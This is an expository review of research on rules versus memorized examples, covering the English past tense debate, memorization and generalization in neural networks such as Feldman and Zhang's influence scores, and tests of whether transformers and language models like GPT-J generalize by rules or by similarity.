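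$$p^{*}=\frac{\text{hits}+0.5}{\text{scope}+1} \qquad\qquad \text{confidence}=p^{*}-z\sqrt{\frac{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}{\text{scope}}}$$

Here *z* sets how heavily the program penalizes small samples. If *z* is 1, a rule that is right for its only verb has a confidence of 0.32. A rule that is right for five verbs out of five has 0.79, and one that is right for 990 out of 1,000 has 0.99. The first two rules make no errors on the training data, but there is less evidence that they will work for other verbs.

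For a new verb, the program finds every change that could apply and scores each result by the most reliable rule that produces it. The table shows the program's scores for the invented verb "plim" beside people's ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, as given in Hayes (2009), *Embedding Grammar in a Quantitative Framework*.

| Past tense of "plim" | People's rating | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| plimmed | 6.1 | 0.97 |
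| plum | 4.2 | 0.41 |
| plam | 3.6 | 0.19 |

Albright and Hayes trained the program on 4,253 verbs. When they held back a tenth of the verbs at a time and tested the program on them, its first choice of past tense was almost always regular, even for irregular verbs. They consider this correct, because they think speakers produce existing irregular forms only from memory. Their account therefore still relies on memory for "went", but it differs from the dual-route theory in how it explains the way people handle verbs they have not heard before.

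### Testing people on invented verbs

To compare the theories, Albright and Hayes chose 41 invented verbs of four kinds. The program predicted that "blafe" would sound especially good as a regular verb, because existing verbs that end in a voiceless fricative are all regular. It predicted that "spling" would sound especially good as an irregular verb, because it resembles "fling", "cling" and "sting". It also predicted that "bize" would sound good either way, and that "gude" would not sound especially good either way.

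People saw each verb in a short passage and filled in its past tense. Some also rated several possible answers. The program's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.75 for regular forms and 0.57 for irregular ones, and with how often people volunteered each form at 0.70 and 0.33, respectively. People generally preferred regular forms, but they gave "splung" an average rating of 5.45 and "splinged" 4.36.

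People preferred regular forms for verbs in groups that are reliably regular. This is hard to explain with the dual-route theory, because if one rule produces every regular past tense, "blafed" should sound no better than "guded". Sandeep Prasada and Pinker had seen a similar effect in 1993, but they attributed it to some of their invented stems sounding odd. Albright and Hayes avoided this problem by using stems that all sounded like possible English words.

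Competition from irregular forms might also explain the effect, since "splinged" could sound bad because "splung" sounds good. Albright and Hayes tested this statistically and found that competition did not account for the whole difference. A defender of the two-route theory could still suppose that memory stores regular forms too, so that "blafed" sounds better because it resembles "laughed". This would explain the ratings, but memory would then have part of the role that the theory had given only to the rule.

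Similarity to stored words doesn't fully explain the ratings either. *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (Albright and Hayes, 2003) also tested an analogical model, adapted from the generalized context model, which judged each new past tense only by the verb's similarity to existing verbs. The model could not capture some of the patterns that depend on a particular part of a word. For example, verbs ending in voiceless fricatives may have only that type of final sound in common, but a measure of overall similarity also counts resemblances elsewhere in the word.

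The model also gave too much weight to single close neighbours. For example, "get" supports "gozz" as the past tense of "gezz", and "say" supports "zed" for "zay", but people did not generally produce such forms. A single exception was usually a poor guide to what people would say for an invented verb, whereas in the pronunciation task of Daelemans and colleagues, one unusual word such as "cello" could be the best guide to another.

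### Analogy was not finished

The failure of one analogical model does not show that all of them fail. *The English past tense*, a reply to Albright and Hayes, reports that Royal Skousen's analogical model does as well as the rule learner. Skousen's model discards groups of stored examples that behave inconsistently, which can filter out some misleading resemblances. Albright and Hayes had tried this model but found no settings that gave good correlations with their data. The disagreement suggests that the result depends a lot on how researchers code the words and set up the model.

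Instance-based models had also fit earlier data well. In *Analogy and the dual-route model of morphology*, Eddington (2000) used two such models to reproduce Prasada and Pinker's results without a rule. In *Morphological Convergence as On-line Lexical Analogy*, Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020) had people play a cooperative game with an automated partner that favoured certain past tenses for invented verbs. People's choices then shifted towards their partner's. Both a rule learner and an instance-based model helped explain which forms people chose, but only the instance-based model captured the shift.

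The rule learner has also held up. In *Were We There Already?*, Wilson and Li (2021) found that rules learned by minimal generalization alone were still competitive at predicting people's ratings of invented words in German, English and Dutch. Albright and Hayes's evidence is therefore strong against a single rule that ignores sound and against models based on overall resemblance, but weaker against analogical models that can pick out the relevant parts of words.

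### Modern networks and a Spanish pattern

In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the English past tense with an encoder-decoder, a network that reads one word symbol by symbol and then writes another. It overcame most of Pinker and Prince's objections. The following year, Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly and found that how well it matched people's judgments of invented verbs varied from run to run. Even when they combined the runs, it matched those judgments less well than the older rule learner did. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, by Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, summarizes the correlations as ranging from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones.

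Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues studied an irregular pattern in Spanish. The verb *poner* ("to put") has the stem *pon-* in *pones* ("you put"), but *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put") and in all the present subjunctive forms, such as *ponga*. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern, and neither sound nor meaning seems to explain why the "I" form shares its stem with the subjunctive.

In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five types of transformer on Spanish verbs. Each network received two forms of a verb and had to produce a third. The three networks that ignored the order of the grammatical labels, such as "first person" and "singular", did best. When only 10% of the training verbs were irregular, these three chose the right stem for 68% to 75% of the irregular verbs'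 forms in the test, compared with 40% and 57% for the other two. None of the test verbs had appeared in training, so the networks could not simply have recalled the answers.

However, the networks did not extend the pattern to invented verbs as people do. In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers who completed the same task used the irregular stem in 37% of their answers for the "I" form and 27% to 29% of those for the subjunctive. The three better networks used it for 79% to 88% of subjunctive forms but at most 4% of "I" forms, in effect treating it as a mark of the subjunctive.

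The invented verbs alternated between consonants in ways that real Spanish verbs do not, as in *bus-* and *but-*. The networks may have failed because these alternations were unfamiliar, so their failure is not clear evidence that they hadn't learned the Spanish pattern.

In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, simpler transformers used the irregular stem for 43% to 49% of invented verbs, compared with 33% for people. The transformers trained on mostly regular verbs, or on equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs, used it more often when an invented verb resembled a real irregular one. People showed no reliable effect of similarity, but the analysis included only about 750 human answers, compared with about 8,000 from each group of networks. People's behaviour may also depend on the language and the task. In an Italian experiment where people chose between two forms, about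 60% preferred the irregular one.

The five types of transformer also learned regular verbs badly when 90% of the verbs in training were irregular, with accuracy on regular verbs falling to between 24% and 29%. The models generalized the pattern that most training verbs followed, even though keeping the same stem throughout is simpler. Pinker's group had argued that people can generalize a pattern without such a majority, because German speakers treat the uncommon plural ending *-s* as a default. McClelland and Patterson dispute this example because names don't always take *-s*. People named Mann are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken".

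### Can a network learn an exception and then lose it?

One of Pinker and Prince's objections was that the U-shaped curve depended on a sudden change in the training verbs. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, looked for the same curve with a fixed mixture of training examples. The networks were small and learned numbers instead of words. For most inputs between 0 and 1, the correct output followed a sine wave. The exceptions were inputs between 0.55 and 0.70, for which the correct output was 0.8 higher than the wave.

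Sabatelli measured how far the network's output for exceptions lay above the sine wave. A distance of 0 means that the network treats the exceptions as regular, and 0.8 means that it gets them right. On average, this distance reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 as the network learned the wave, and then rose towards 0.8. The fall was about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the training examples, and almost zero when they made up 40%. Sabatelli also replaced the sine wave with three other curves. The distance dipped with two of them but hardly at all with the third.

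So a network can get worse at exceptions while it learns a regularity, even if its training data stays the same. But its early success on the exceptions may come partly from the fact that an untrained network of this kind usually outputs numbers near 0. With the sine wave, the correct outputs average about 0.1 for the exceptions and about −0.7 for the regular cases, so a network that outputs 0 for everything already scores about 0.7 on Sabatelli's measure. The two other curves that produced a dip also have exceptions close to 0. For the curve without a dip, the exceptions average about 1.3 and the regular values about 0.5, so a network that starts near 0 reaches the regular values first.

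Sabatelli also reports that the error on exceptions fell at first, so the networks probably learned something about them. Repeating the experiment with exceptions further from 0 would show how much they learned. The exceptions are next to each other and all differ from the wave by the same amount, so they are more like "sing" and "ring" than "went". Hayes suggests a different reason for the dip in children, that they first memorize pairs of words and only later use them to work out a grammar.

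### What a single set of weights leaves undecided

These networks show that the same weights can support a general pattern and exceptions to it, so the existence of both "walked" and "went" does not prove that there are two mechanisms. It does not rule them out either, because training could lead a network to use some units mainly for exceptions and others mainly for the regular pattern.

Damage that harms irregular verbs more than regular ones does not necessarily show that exceptions are stored in a separate memory. McClelland and Patterson describe a network, built by Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg, in which a single system handles sounds and meanings together and produces both kinds of past tense. Damage to its units for meaning harms irregular verbs more, because meaning helps the network treat a particular verb as special.

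Rule-based models and networks have also become harder to tell apart. McClelland and Patterson acknowledge that a model might make the same predictions as a network if it had many rules of varying strength and also stored information about particular words. The Minimal Generalization Learner already has rules of varying strength. A network that gives "splung" as the past tense of "spling" might be using something like a narrow rule about verbs in "-ing", or the verb's similarity to "fling" and "sting". *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines this question using the nouns that a language model forms from adjectives.

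## Does memorizing rare training examples help a neural network with new ones?

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) recounts how experiments with random labels contradicted the expectation that a model able to memorize its training data would do badly on new data. That expectation came from statistical theory, which had suggested that such a model would fit chance features of its sample.

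In the best known of these experiments, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with either the real labels or random ones. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On test images, it scored 86% after training on the real labels and 10%, no better than guessing, after training on random ones. A larger network fitted 95% of the random labels assigned to more than a million photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

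So a network that could have memorized every label still learned something general when the labels followed a pattern. This shows that being able to memorize does not stop a network from generalizing, but it does not show that memorizing helps. The network trained on real labels had memorized some of them too. It got all its training images right but only 86% of new ones, so it would probably have got about 14% of the training images wrong if it had not trained on them.

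### Why a learner might need to fit single examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason for fitting even atypical examples. A category such as "bird" contains many subtypes, such as a particular species photographed from a particular angle. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Even a large training set will include only one example of some subtypes. A learning algorithm can't distinguish a lone example of a rare subtype that will appear again from an outlier that won't.

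Suppose 1,000 rare subtypes each make up 0.01% of the data, and the learner trains on 10,000 items. On average, each subtype appears once, but the probability that a given one appears exactly once is:

$$10{,}000\times 0.0001\times 0.9999^{9{,}999}\approx 0.37$$

About 368 of the subtypes therefore appear exactly once, another 368 never appear, and the remaining 264 appear at least twice. The 368 that appear once make up about 3.7% of future cases. Suppose the learner can label a subtype correctly after fitting one example of it, but otherwise has to guess among ten categories. If it doesn't fit examples of subtypes that appear only once, it gets only a tenth of these future cases right, which adds about 3.3 percentage points to its error.

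Now suppose another 10% of the data consists of outliers, from a million subtypes that each account for one item in ten million. The training set will contain about 1,000 of these outliers, nearly all from different subtypes, so only 27% of the examples that are the only one from their subtype are worth fitting. The learner cannot distinguish those from the rest. If it fits them all, it still avoids the extra 3.3 points of error, because in this example fitting an outlier doesn't increase the error on other items.

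Feldman proves a more general version of this:

$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of single examples not fitted})$$

Here *τ*₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that appeared once in training. In the example, it is 27% of 0.01%, or 0.0027%, plus a negligible contribution from the freaks. Feldman also calculates the added error from not fitting single examples when subtypes follow a Zipf distribution, a standard long tail in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subtypes, 50,000 training items and ten categories, the added error is about 7 percentage points, on top of a minimum error of about 15%.

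Refusing to fit single examples noticeably lowers accuracy on new ones only if the data has many subtypes that are likely to appear about once in the training set. If every subtype is either very common or extremely rare, accuracy barely changes. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

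The argument also assumes that fitting one example changes the learner's predictions for others of the same subtype, which Feldman calls coupling. A lookup table has no coupling, but a nearest-neighbour program does, and Feldman expects neural networks to have it too. If so, memorizing a rare example helps because the network also generalizes from it, much as keeping "cello" helped a program pronounce "cellist".

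### Which test images depend on one training image?

If Feldman is right, some training examples should make a large difference to a few particular new items and very little difference to anything else. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such examples in three sets of images. They gave each training image a memorization score, which is a version of the counterfactual score described earlier (accuracy on the image with it in the training set, minus accuracy without it). They also calculated its influence on each test image:

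$$\operatorname{infl}(i,j)=\Pr[h(x'_j)=y'_j\mid i\in S]-\Pr[h(x'_j)=y'_j\mid i\notin S]$$

Here *h* is the trained network, *S* is its training set, *i* is a training image, and *x*′ⱼ is a test image with the label *y*′ⱼ.

Removing each image in turn and retraining would have taken millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the smaller sets, each network on a random 70% of the training images. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train on any given image and 1,200 do not. If 95% of the first group and 10% of the second label that image correctly, its memorization score is the difference, 0.85. If the two groups label a certain test image correctly 60% and 35% of the time, the training image's influence on that test image is 0.25.

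Images with memorization scores near 0 looked typical of their categories, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random.

This difference is fairly small, but it probably understates the value of the useful images, since the highly memorized set also included mislabelled ones that the network didn't need. On the other hand, memorization may not account for the whole difference, because an unusual photograph may also help the network learn features that many other images share.

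The influence scores are more direct evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images with the same label in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Images | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
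| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. As the theory predicts, the removed images had helped with particular test images and hardly at all with the rest. But Feldman and Zhang had chosen them because they matched something in this test set, so removing the same images would probably lower accuracy less on a new test set.

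For some of the pairs, labeling the new image was also close to recall. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, especially in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked very similar without coming from the same series. When a network uses one of these training images to label the other image in the pair, it does what people did with near-copies of rocks, although the evidence doesn't show that it stores the image as a separate record.

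Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation. They took features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the final layer on each subset. Only 38 images then had memorization scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The network that supplied the features had already learned to place even unusual images close to others in their category. The basic exemplar model, by contrast, stores an unusual item at a fixed point in its feature space.

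### When fitting exceptions does harm

Zhang and colleagues also randomized the labels of only some CIFAR-10 training images. The networks still fitted every label, and their test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

Feldman's argument supports fitting only some wrong labels. For a lone example, the given label may be the best guess even if many labels are wrong. But if a mislabelled cat closely resembles 50 correctly labelled ones, a learner should go by the 50 correct labels. A network that fits the wrong label anyway may repeat the mistake on new cats, as the nearest-neighbour rule would. Feldman thinks aggressive memorization works well on standard image datasets because they contain few labelling errors, and most of those are on atypical items.

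Memorization can also stop a network from learning a better pattern. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs fit this pattern, and the network first learns to use the background, because that is easier, and gets those 900 right. It could get the other 100 right by learning what the animals look like, but it could also memorize each one by some irrelevant detail, such as a particular cloud. If it memorizes them, its training error falls to zero, and training no longer pushes it to learn what the animals look like. If cows and camels appear equally often on both backgrounds in new photographs, it will be right only half the time.

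Bayat and colleagues simulated this with artificial data. The network at first relied on the misleading feature but eventually learned the right one when the items had no individual details to memorize. If the items had such details, it memorized the exceptions and failed on new exceptions. They also proved a similar result for linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of features, provided that the misleading feature is much easier to learn and each item has enough individual detail.

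Bayat and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Waterbirds, a set of pictures where most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. An ordinary network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 72.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. It also memorized the birds on unusual backgrounds more than the others. The researchers then had networks classify pictures they had not been trained on, and used the results to direct training towards the pictures those networks got wrong. Memorization scores fell and accuracy on the worst combination rose to 88.1%, although average accuracy fell to 90.4%.

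This improvement is weak evidence that memorization caused the problem, because the method also changes which pictures matter most during training. A rival method that gives more weight to poorly predicted pictures reached 90.4% on the worst group.

A cow on sand is also a rare subtype, so by Feldman's argument, memorizing it might help with new examples. Whether it does depends on which features the network uses. The network may recognize the next cow on sand if it has connected the label with the cow's horns, but not if it has connected the label with a cloud. The memorization score could be high in both cases, so only the example's influence on other images would show the difference.

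### Suppressing memorization directly

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reduce memorization during ordinary training. They gave every image a random label as well as its real one, and trained a small extra layer to predict the random label from the network's features. The layer can do this only if those features distinguish individual images. By the end of training on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, even though the rest of the network had trained only on the real ones.

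The researchers then penalized the network for producing features that made this possible. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 even a small penalty lowered accuracy. They suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of some subtypes. This would fit Feldman and Zhang's finding that single training images affected a larger share of test images in CIFAR-100 than in ImageNet, although near-duplicates may explain part of that difference.

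The two experiments used different types of network, so the datasets may not be the only reason the results differed. On CIFAR-100, the penalty made individual images harder to tell apart in the network's features but left accuracy on the real training labels unchanged.

### Combining things seen only once

A memorized example can also help with items that do not closely resemble it. Suppose a learner knows that bread costs £2 and sees two receipts, one for bread and saffron totalling £9 and one for bread and truffles totalling £14. It can work out that the saffron costs £7 and the truffles £12, and so predict £19 for saffron and truffles together, although neither receipt contained both.

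*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that memorization can help certain linear models make predictions for new examples that combine many features, even if each feature appeared only once in training. If the training answers contain random errors, the model memorizes those too, so its predictions get worse as the new examples combine more of these features.

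They also trained networks to add the values of three handwritten digits, and included some unfamiliar characters that each appeared exactly once. Networks that processed each character separately could handle new combinations of two such characters if they had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if they processed all three images together, or if a strong penalty on large weights had kept them from memorizing. Such a penalty can also affect other parts of learning, but the comparison between the two designs shows that memorization was not enough unless the network also kept what it learned about one character separate from what it learned about the others.

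### Evidence from language models

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 words and two million grammatical sentences, all equally likely. A learner that knew the grammar perfectly but remembered no sentences would give each grammatical sentence a probability of one in two million. The two larger networks eventually gave the training sentences higher probabilities than that, and their predictions for unseen sentences got worse.

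In this language, one sentence gives no information about another beyond the grammar, so memorizing old sentences doesn't help a network predict new ones. Because probabilities must add up to one, a network that already knows the grammar can assign higher probability to the training sentences only by assigning lower probability to others. The result is consistent with Feldman's theory, in which memorization helps only if the data have a suitable long tail. Little can be inferred from it about natural text, which contains many names and facts that no grammar could predict.

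Findings from larger language models are mixed. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites several studies that link memorization to worse generalization, especially in logic, mathematics and coding, and another in which memorizing wrong labels did not harm reasoning about facts. It proposes having a model memorize data by rote first, then training it further to use that data more generally. Feldman and Zhang's findings are more direct, because they measured how single training examples affected particular test items. Repeating their method on a large language model would mean training it thousands of times.

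## Do trained networks generalize by rules or by similarity to examples?

Researchers can study how a network generalizes with a method from psychology that needs far less computing than retraining the network thousands of times. They choose the training examples so that a learner that follows a rule and one that goes by overall similarity should give different answers for a new item, then see which answer the network gives.

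### A test with daxes and feps

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) illustrates this with objects that vary in colour and shape. Green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner sees some named objects and then has to name a green circle, which was not among them. The training has three versions.

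| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | Answer from a rule | Answer from overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Either | Either |
| Zero-shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles | Dax | Either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner picks up more easily. In the zero-shot condition, circles are new, and both kinds of learner should say "dax" because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps.

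Partial exposure adds purple circles, which are also feps. Feps now come in both shapes, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule can ignore shape and still answer "dax" for the green circle. A learner that goes by overall similarity could answer either way, because the green circle matches the daxes in colour and some of the feps in shape. Dasgupta and colleagues say that people typically answer "dax".

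The score is the accuracy lost between the last two conditions:

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{zero-shot}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

A network that is right 95% of the time after zero-shot training and 60% after partial exposure scores 0.35, the difference between the two accuracies. A score of 0 counts as rule-based, and higher scores count as more exemplar-based. "Exemplar-based" here means that the learner uses many features, including ones it doesn't need. The test does not measure what the learner has stored.

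### Between a linear model and a Gaussian process

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the score on models whose behaviour they already understood. The items were points in a plane, grouped in four clusters, and only one coordinate determined the label. A linear model scored 0. A Gaussian process, which predicts a new point's label from its closeness to all the training points, scored high, and even higher when similarity fell more steeply with distance.

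A neural network with one hidden layer of two units scored between them. Wider networks were more exemplar-based, up to a point, and the score rose sharply between 2 and 16 hidden units. Arranging the 16 units in four layers of four did not raise it further, although deeper networks can represent more complicated boundaries. A network therefore needs some flexibility to score high, but flexibility alone does not determine the score.

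Partial exposure also creates a correlation between shape and name, since all the circles in training are feps. To check whether this correlation explained the lower accuracy, Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of training items with the same correlation, 0.58. Accuracy was much higher with these mixtures, and they concluded that the score measures something other than this correlation. However, any other mixture with that correlation has to include some green circles, the combination used in the test. Those examples would raise accuracy by themselves, so the comparison shows that the correlation does not fully explain the lower accuracy, but it does not isolate the other causes.

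### Film reviews and faces

The same test works on real data if researchers can find two suitable features. Dasgupta and colleagues had a small network judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and equally often in positive and negative ones. The network correctly classified 84% of the held-out reviews after zero-shot training, but only 30.1% after partial exposure, for a score of 0.54.

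A learner that gives equal weight to two equally good matches should get about 50%, so equal weighting alone can't explain 30.1%. The network learned "film" more easily than sentiment, and it was right only 19.7% of the time when the cues conflicted. Its high score therefore reflects a tendency to use both features combined with a bias toward the wrong one.

The tests on photographs of celebrities' faces separate these two effects better. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image networks of many sizes on six pairs of attributes. In some pairs, one attribute was easier to learn than the other ("male" was easier than "high cheekbones"), while in others, such as "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick", the two were about equally easy. The networks scored higher when the irrelevant attribute was the easier one. But the fitted trend still gave a positive score for pairs with no difference in difficulty,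 so the networks had some tendency to use both attributes even then. The size of the network did not affect the score.

Adding accurate examples to a network's training can therefore make it perform worse. In one test, a network learned to tell men from women without seeing any blond men. It classified 60.2% of blond men correctly when its training included blond women, and 75.1% when the researchers left those women out. If the network had learned to ignore hair colour, including the blond women should not have changed its answers.

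Using extra features can be better than applying one rule everywhere. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a single rule can go wrong on data with many rare subtypes, which is where Feldman's argument for memorization applies. The score measures how a network generalizes when the training data leave the answer open, and the better way to generalize depends on the data.

### Examples in the prompt

A transformer can learn from examples through training, which changes its weights. It can also learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied the partial-exposure test to both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

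The researchers used artificial items, each made of two lists of 32 numbers, one list per feature, so that neither feature was easier to learn. To test learning in the weights, they trained transformers on three of the four feature combinations, keeping each combination's label fixed, and then presented the fourth. The transformers followed the one-feature rule every time in all ten training runs.

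To test learning from the prompt, the researchers trained transformers on sequences in which the labels changed at random, so the transformers had to work out the answer from the examples in the prompt. This training favoured neither rules nor similarity, because each query was the same kind of item as some of the examples. When the researchers then put the three combinations in the prompt and asked about the fourth, the transformers chose the two competing labels equally often. The prompt also contained items with a third label, so the researchers could distinguish this even split from random guessing among all the labels.

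The first result is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests, in which networks also answered from their weights but tended to use both features. Chan and colleagues used a different kind of network and much cleaner data than film reviews or faces, and either could explain the difference. Neural networks therefore don't always tend to use extra features.

Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion weights, already trained on web text. They might tell it that a red triangle and a red square are each a "hib" and a blue square is a "fep", then ask it to name a blue triangle. If colour decides the name, the answer is "fep". Because the model might already be biased towards colour, they compared its answers with those to a control prompt that left out the red square, which made colour and shape equally informative.

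The model preferred colour in the control prompt. Compared with that control, it followed colour more often when the examples supported a colour rule, and shape more often when they supported a shape rule. Overall similarity would not produce these changes. The red square shares nothing with the blue triangle, so adding the square should leave the answer unchanged or, in a model that sums similarities, push the answer slightly towards "hib". The language model therefore generalized partly by rules from the examples in its prompt. A version with 7 billion weights relied less on rules, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly as overall similarity predicts.

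The researchers suggest that larger models learn from language to look for rules, since words combine in regular ways. To support this, they trained a transformer on artificial prompts that could only be answered with a one-feature rule, and it then applied such rules to new prompts. This shows that suitable training can produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary text does. The researchers did not test how the language models used information stored in their weights, which would have required controlling the training text.

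### What small transformers do with a prompt

More recent work examines the internal workings of transformers as well as their outputs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers to continue sequences of symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. They varied how many different chains the training sequences came from.

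A transformer could solve this task in two main ways. It could work out which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which it would have to store in its weights. Or it could count what followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so counting gives B a probability of 0.67. Now suppose the transformer was trained on just two equally common chains that differ only in what follows A. In the first chain, B follows 90% of the time and C 10%, and in the second these figures are reversed. The sequence is nine times as likely to have come from the first chain, so a transformer that identifies chains would give B a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

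Identifying the chain gives good predictions from a shorter sequence than counting does, but it fails on chains that were not in training. Transformers trained on few chains ended up identifying the chain, while those trained on many used counting. Gibson and colleagues removed connections one at a time and found that each strategy uses a different set of components. For counting, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads the symbols that followed them.

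Gibson and colleagues call the first strategy memorization and the second generalization. The second also looks more like an exemplar model, since it compares the current symbol with earlier examples and copies what followed them. Transformers that rely on similarity to the examples in a prompt may therefore be using a very general procedure learned in training. The experiment did not include the partial-exposure test, so it does not show that this mechanism produced Chan and colleagues' results.

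*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a task on which comparison with examples must fail. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 if its neighbourhood contains an odd number of 1s. The researchers withheld one neighbourhood from the direct training. With neighbourhoods of three cells, for instance, 111 should give 1, but its closest neighbours, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, an exemplar model that has stored the other seven patterns gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.23. Changing the attention weights does not help, because for any weights the stored patterns with the wrong answer have the larger total similarity. (These eight patterns have the structure of type VI, the hardest of the six ways to divide eight figures.)

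Two-layer transformers nevertheless got the withheld case right, with up to 100% accuracy, and the researchers recovered an exact version of the rule from a transformer's weights. Similarity in the original features can't explain this result. It shows what small transformers can learn from artificial data, and the researchers do not claim that language models work this way.

### Nouns from invented adjectives

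In the tests with daxes and with cells, a rule always gives the right answer, but much of language is less regular. English can turn an adjective into a noun with *-ity* or *-ness*, as in "availability" and "selfishness", and the choice is only partly predictable. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint published in the journal PNAS in 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J selects the suffix. They picked GPT-J, which has about 6 billion weights, because its training text is public.

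They invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the training text. They then compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns, using 12 prompts. For comparison, they trained two models on the real adjectives and nouns in the same text: the Minimal Generalization Learner, which learns rules of varying reliability, and the generalized context model. They trained one version of each model that counted every word once (types) and another that counted every occurrence (tokens).

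The table gives the number of real nouns of each kind and the proportion of GPT-J's choices that each model matched.

| Ending | Invented example | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | tegornable | 11,081 | 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| *-ish* | friquish | 0 | 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
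| *-ive* | cormasive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| *-ous* | momogorous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The first two endings can't separate the theories, because all four models always predict *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*. For the two variable endings, the exemplar model that counts tokens (every occurrence of a word) matches GPT-J best. For example, the rule learner predicts *-ity* for the invented adjective "pepulative" because it has a reliable rule that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*. The exemplar model also predicts *-ity* when it counts types (each distinct word once), because 88 of the nouns formed from real adjectives in *-lative* end in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. When the exemplar model counts tokens, close neighbours like this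 one make it predict *-ness*, as GPT-J does.

The evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. For *-ive*, the best exemplar model was not reliably better than the rule learner that counted tokens. Even the best model failed to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices, compared with about five in ten for guessing. The exemplar model that counted types did worse than both rule learners on both variable endings. The results therefore favour similarity weighted by how often each word occurs, not exemplar models in general.

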